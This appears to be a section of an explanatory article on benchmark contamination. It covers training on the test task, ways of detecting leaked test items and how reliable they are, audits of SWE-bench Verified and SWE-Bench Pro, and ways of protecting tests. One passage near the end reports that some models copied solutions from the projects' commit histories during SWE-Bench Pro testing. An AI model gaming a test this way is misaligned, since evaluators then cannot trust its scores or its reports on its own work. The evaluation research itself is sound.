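A model can also improve on a test by training on the same kind of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models. Among the 56 models tested, all of which had only been pretrained, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k than older models trained with the same amount of computing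 power.

They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k. The older models gained much more, and the gaps between older and newer models shrank to about half a point. This suggests that the newer models' advantage came mostly from having already trained on similar material.

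Leaked MMLU items are a less likely explanation, because the gap depended on the format of the questions. Newer models did better when models saw the four options and had to pick one, but the gap nearly vanished when the researchers instead compared the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, switching to the multiple-choice format was enough to produce gaps of 11 to 12 points.

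"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common. Fine-tuning every model makes it fairer to compare what models can learn to do, but it requires permission to fine-tune each one and does not measure how well a model works as released.

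Training on leaked items can also raise a model's score on unseen items from the same benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Olmo 3's score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the mysteries it had seen and to 87.3% on the others. It did not improve on a different set of detective puzzles.

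Comparing seen with unseen items would have put the effect at 0.6 points, although the leak had added more than 20 points to both. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, exact copies added 16.6 points on seen items but only 2.4 on unseen ones. Bordt and colleagues had checked for this kind of spillover in pretraining and found none. A heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on held-out questions, and a clean one scored 41.9%.

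### Larger models and later leaks

It is unclear how far these results apply to the leading models, which are much larger. Larger models memorise more from each exposure, but developers also train them on more text. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. In Bordt's experiments, the gain from four exposures grew from 6 points in the smallest model to about 16 in the two largest, but we cannot tell from small models whether it would stay at that level. Meta estimated that overlap with the training data raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. The overlapping items were not chosen at random, however, so these estimates may partly reflect other differences between the items.

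Items leaked late in training could raise the score more, because the model has less time to forget them. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows the forgetting caused by weight decay. Bordt and colleagues did not study post-training, where datasets are smaller.

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the data for Olmo 3's final stage of training, which rewarded the model for good answers. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. If the copies caused all of it, the model gained about 9 points on the leaked puzzles. But this kind of training can also improve reasoning in general, and only a second run without the copies could separate the two effects.

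## How can a leak be found, and how can a test be protected?

Unless researchers inserted the test items into the training data themselves, they have to look for evidence of a leak, and what they can find depends on their access to the model. A developer can search the training data directly. Outsiders can sometimes get the probabilities a model assigns to each word, but for most leading models they see only the answers.

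### Searching the training data

The simplest method is text matching, in which the developer looks for long runs of words, say 13 in a row, that appear in both a benchmark item and a training document. This finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), a model with 13 billion parameters reached very high scores after training on reworded test items that the usual checks had missed. The paper proposed having a language model judge whether two items are the same problem, and this method found previously unknown overlap in real training datasets.

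A developer can check whether a leak changed a model's score by testing the model on altered versions of the leaked items. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, after finding most of the test's questions and answers in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the altered ones, according to *Section 6*, a third party's summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Every model in the comparison did slightly better on the altered questions, so these may be easier, which could hide a small effect. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of answering questions about images, in its training data. It left out the MMMU-Pro score because equally hard variants were difficult to make.

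### Using a model's probabilities

Without the training data, researchers can check whether a model finds a text suspiciously predictable. The average probability of the text is a weak guide, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least predictable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model considers very unlikely, while training on a text makes its unlikely tokens more probable. If *M* is the set of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

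(1/|*M*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens in *M*. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20, so the score of a 100-token text is an average over its 20 least probable tokens. A high score suggests that the model has seen the text.

The method was tested on 788 Wikipedia articles about events, half old enough to be in the models' training data and half too new. On average, an old article scored higher than a new one 72% of the time (an AUC of 0.72). Guessing would give 50%, and scoring by the average probability of the whole text gave 67%. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the old and new articles also differ in topic.

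Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to avoid comparing different texts. The items in a benchmark usually have no natural order, so a model that has never seen the file should not favour the published order over any other. The researchers measure the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, shuffle the items *m* times, and calculate

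*p* = (number of shuffles with a higher probability + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, *p* is 1/100, meaning that a model with no exposure to the benchmark would produce that result once in 100 tries. A much smaller *p* would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into blocks, compared the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and combined the results.

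To try out the test, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with around 1,000 items. The test detected every set that appeared at least 10 times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. A positive result is strong evidence of a leak, provided the published order of the items is arbitrary. If they are sorted by topic or difficulty, a model that never saw them might favour that order too. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test cannot detect items that leaked in a different order or were scattered across many web pages.

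*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDeC, a detector that measures how often a model becomes less confident about an item when its prompt also includes another item from the same dataset. Such context usually helps with unseen data but can disrupt recall of memorised text. CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from newer ones almost perfectly, but training on similar data can also produce a high score.

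### How reliable the detectors are

Detectors do worse on real benchmarks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models, in cases where the correct verdict was known. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

The results for OLMo 2, an open model, show why that figure is unimpressive. Its post-training data included the training portion of GSM8K but nothing from MMLU or from DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference, a detector that compares suspect items with items known to be unseen, wrongly flagged the training portions of both MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of the model. Those portions may differ from the test portions in style or difficulty, which can cause a false flag. LLM Dataset Inference was correct in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in 9, while answering "not trained on" every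 time would have been correct in 15.

The third detector, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates its own unseen text for comparison, but a typical benchmark is too small to train a good generator. In 32 cases, it was correct 12 times with a benchmark-sized sample and 23 times with far more data.

A detector can also miss a leak because the benchmark has too few items, so "no evidence of contamination" may mean only that the check was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a detector would notice 80% of the time, if it raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

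smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.8 if the scores follow a normal distribution. With 500 items, about 14% would have to leak for such a detector to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak. With the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, about 22% would have to leak. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula inaccurate for small samples.

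Reinforcement learning weakens these signals further because it rewards a model for good answers without training it to reproduce a given text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing on items leaked during reinforcement learning (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*).

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to models that do not reveal word probabilities, by checking whether the added context changes the next token the model produces. This worked well on 11 open models, with an AUC of 0.95 for telling seen datasets from unseen ones, but not on five leading commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were unusable. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models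 scored about the same on texts they had probably seen as on texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues think this is partly because strong models already predict common text so well that context changes few of their predictions.

### What models could recite from SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can also ask a model to recite the test. In February 2026 OpenAI reported doing this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that its engineers had selected from the original SWE-bench. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the gold patch and had 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Other models judged how much each reply revealed and whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much.

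The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest a leak. Given only a task's ID, Gemini described the bug and reproduced the fix, including the exact pattern that the programmers had changed. This result is hard to explain unless Gemini had trained on the task or on the GitHub page behind it. GPT-5.2, given a one-line hint about missing usernames, produced the exact condition in the gold patch, which also checks for a missing password.

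The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of exposure. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix deleted, but those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, and a model taking the test would see them anyway. OpenAI did not say how many tasks the models could recite, so the examples prove exposure but do not show how much it raised the scores.

### A score that should have been impossible

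OpenAI also looked for errors in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details that the task description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other 7 had other faults.

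OpenAI called such tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that failed all 82 could score at most

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score at the time was 80.9%. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, according to *Section 6*. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have solved about 51 of the flawed ones.

One possible explanation is recall, since a model that remembers the real fix may know the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. It may have learned this from Django's release notes, as a human programmer could.

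Anthropic checked for recall by having Claude estimate the probability that each solution was memorised. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect tasks, so its lead is unlikely to have come from reciting whole patches. But the check could miss a model that had memorised only a function name and wrote the rest itself, and on some flawed tasks the name may be all it needs to recall in order to pass.

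Lucky guesses alone cannot account for the score. With a 10% chance on each flawed task, a model would solve about 8 of the 82. To solve 51, it would need an average chance of about 62%, which is too high to call the tasks nearly impossible. A skilled model might often infer the missing details from conventions in the surrounding code, which would mean that OpenAI overstated the flaws. Such inference probably explains part of the score, since OpenAI chose the tasks because an older model struggled with them. Without results for each flawed task, it is impossible to tell how much of the score came from inference and how much from recall.

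A similar puzzle arose with SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Models recalled less of it in the same recitation exercise, and none produced a complete gold patch. By July 2026, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that month. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

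If models had failed all 200 broken tasks, the best possible score would have been 72.6%. Some of these tasks are too easy, though, because their tests accept incomplete fixes. By the first review's count, they make up 4.1% of the benchmark, so treating them as passed raises the limit to 76.7%. The best score was still higher, so a model must have passed some tasks whose flaws should have made it fail. Recall, good inference or cheating could explain this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test.

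### Keeping a test out of the training data

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised benchmark authors to password-protect their files and advised developers to filter their training data strictly for canary strings. A canary string is a unique marker that authors place in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and delete every training document that contains it.

A canary string, a unique marker placed in a benchmark's files, works only if developers search their training data for it and every copy of the benchmark keeps it. Someone who discusses a question on a forum will probably leave the marker out, and so will software that paraphrases the items. The marker also cannot protect the solutions to SWE-bench tasks, because they were in public code repositories before the benchmark existed. A password stops web crawlers from reading a benchmark file, but anyone who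 unlocks it can repost its contents.

Even fresh tests such as LiveCodeBench and GSM1k lose their value once newer models train on them, so some authors keep their items private. This makes errors harder to find, since outside engineers cannot inspect the tasks. Private items can also still leak. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the authors must trust the developer not to train on them. A company can also accidentally train on its own private material, as CursorBench showed.

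Private tests may not stay useful for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied when benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied were saturated, and keeping the test data private seemed to make little difference.

But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even if exactly two were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%. The study also does not test whether privacy prevents contamination. A private benchmark can become saturated because models have improved at the task, and a leaked one can still separate models if some memorised more of it than others. So private tests may give more accurate scores even if they become saturated just as quickly.

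### Answers that did not exist during training

The surest protection is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet, as forecasting tournaments do. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Leaked answers cannot explain the improvement if the systems made their forecasts before the events. Tests that use past events lack this protection. GPT-5.5, for example, apparently knew some of the outcomes already.

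Unsolved mathematical problems offer similar protection. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude cannot have memorised the proof, because none was known. But Alpöge guided the approach, so the result does not show what Claude could have done alone. A single success is also little evidence of how often Claude would solve similar problems.

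A leak is harder to rule out when someone may already have made the same discovery without publishing it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If so, the team's conversations did not leak into Claude's training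 data, but outsiders cannot check this.
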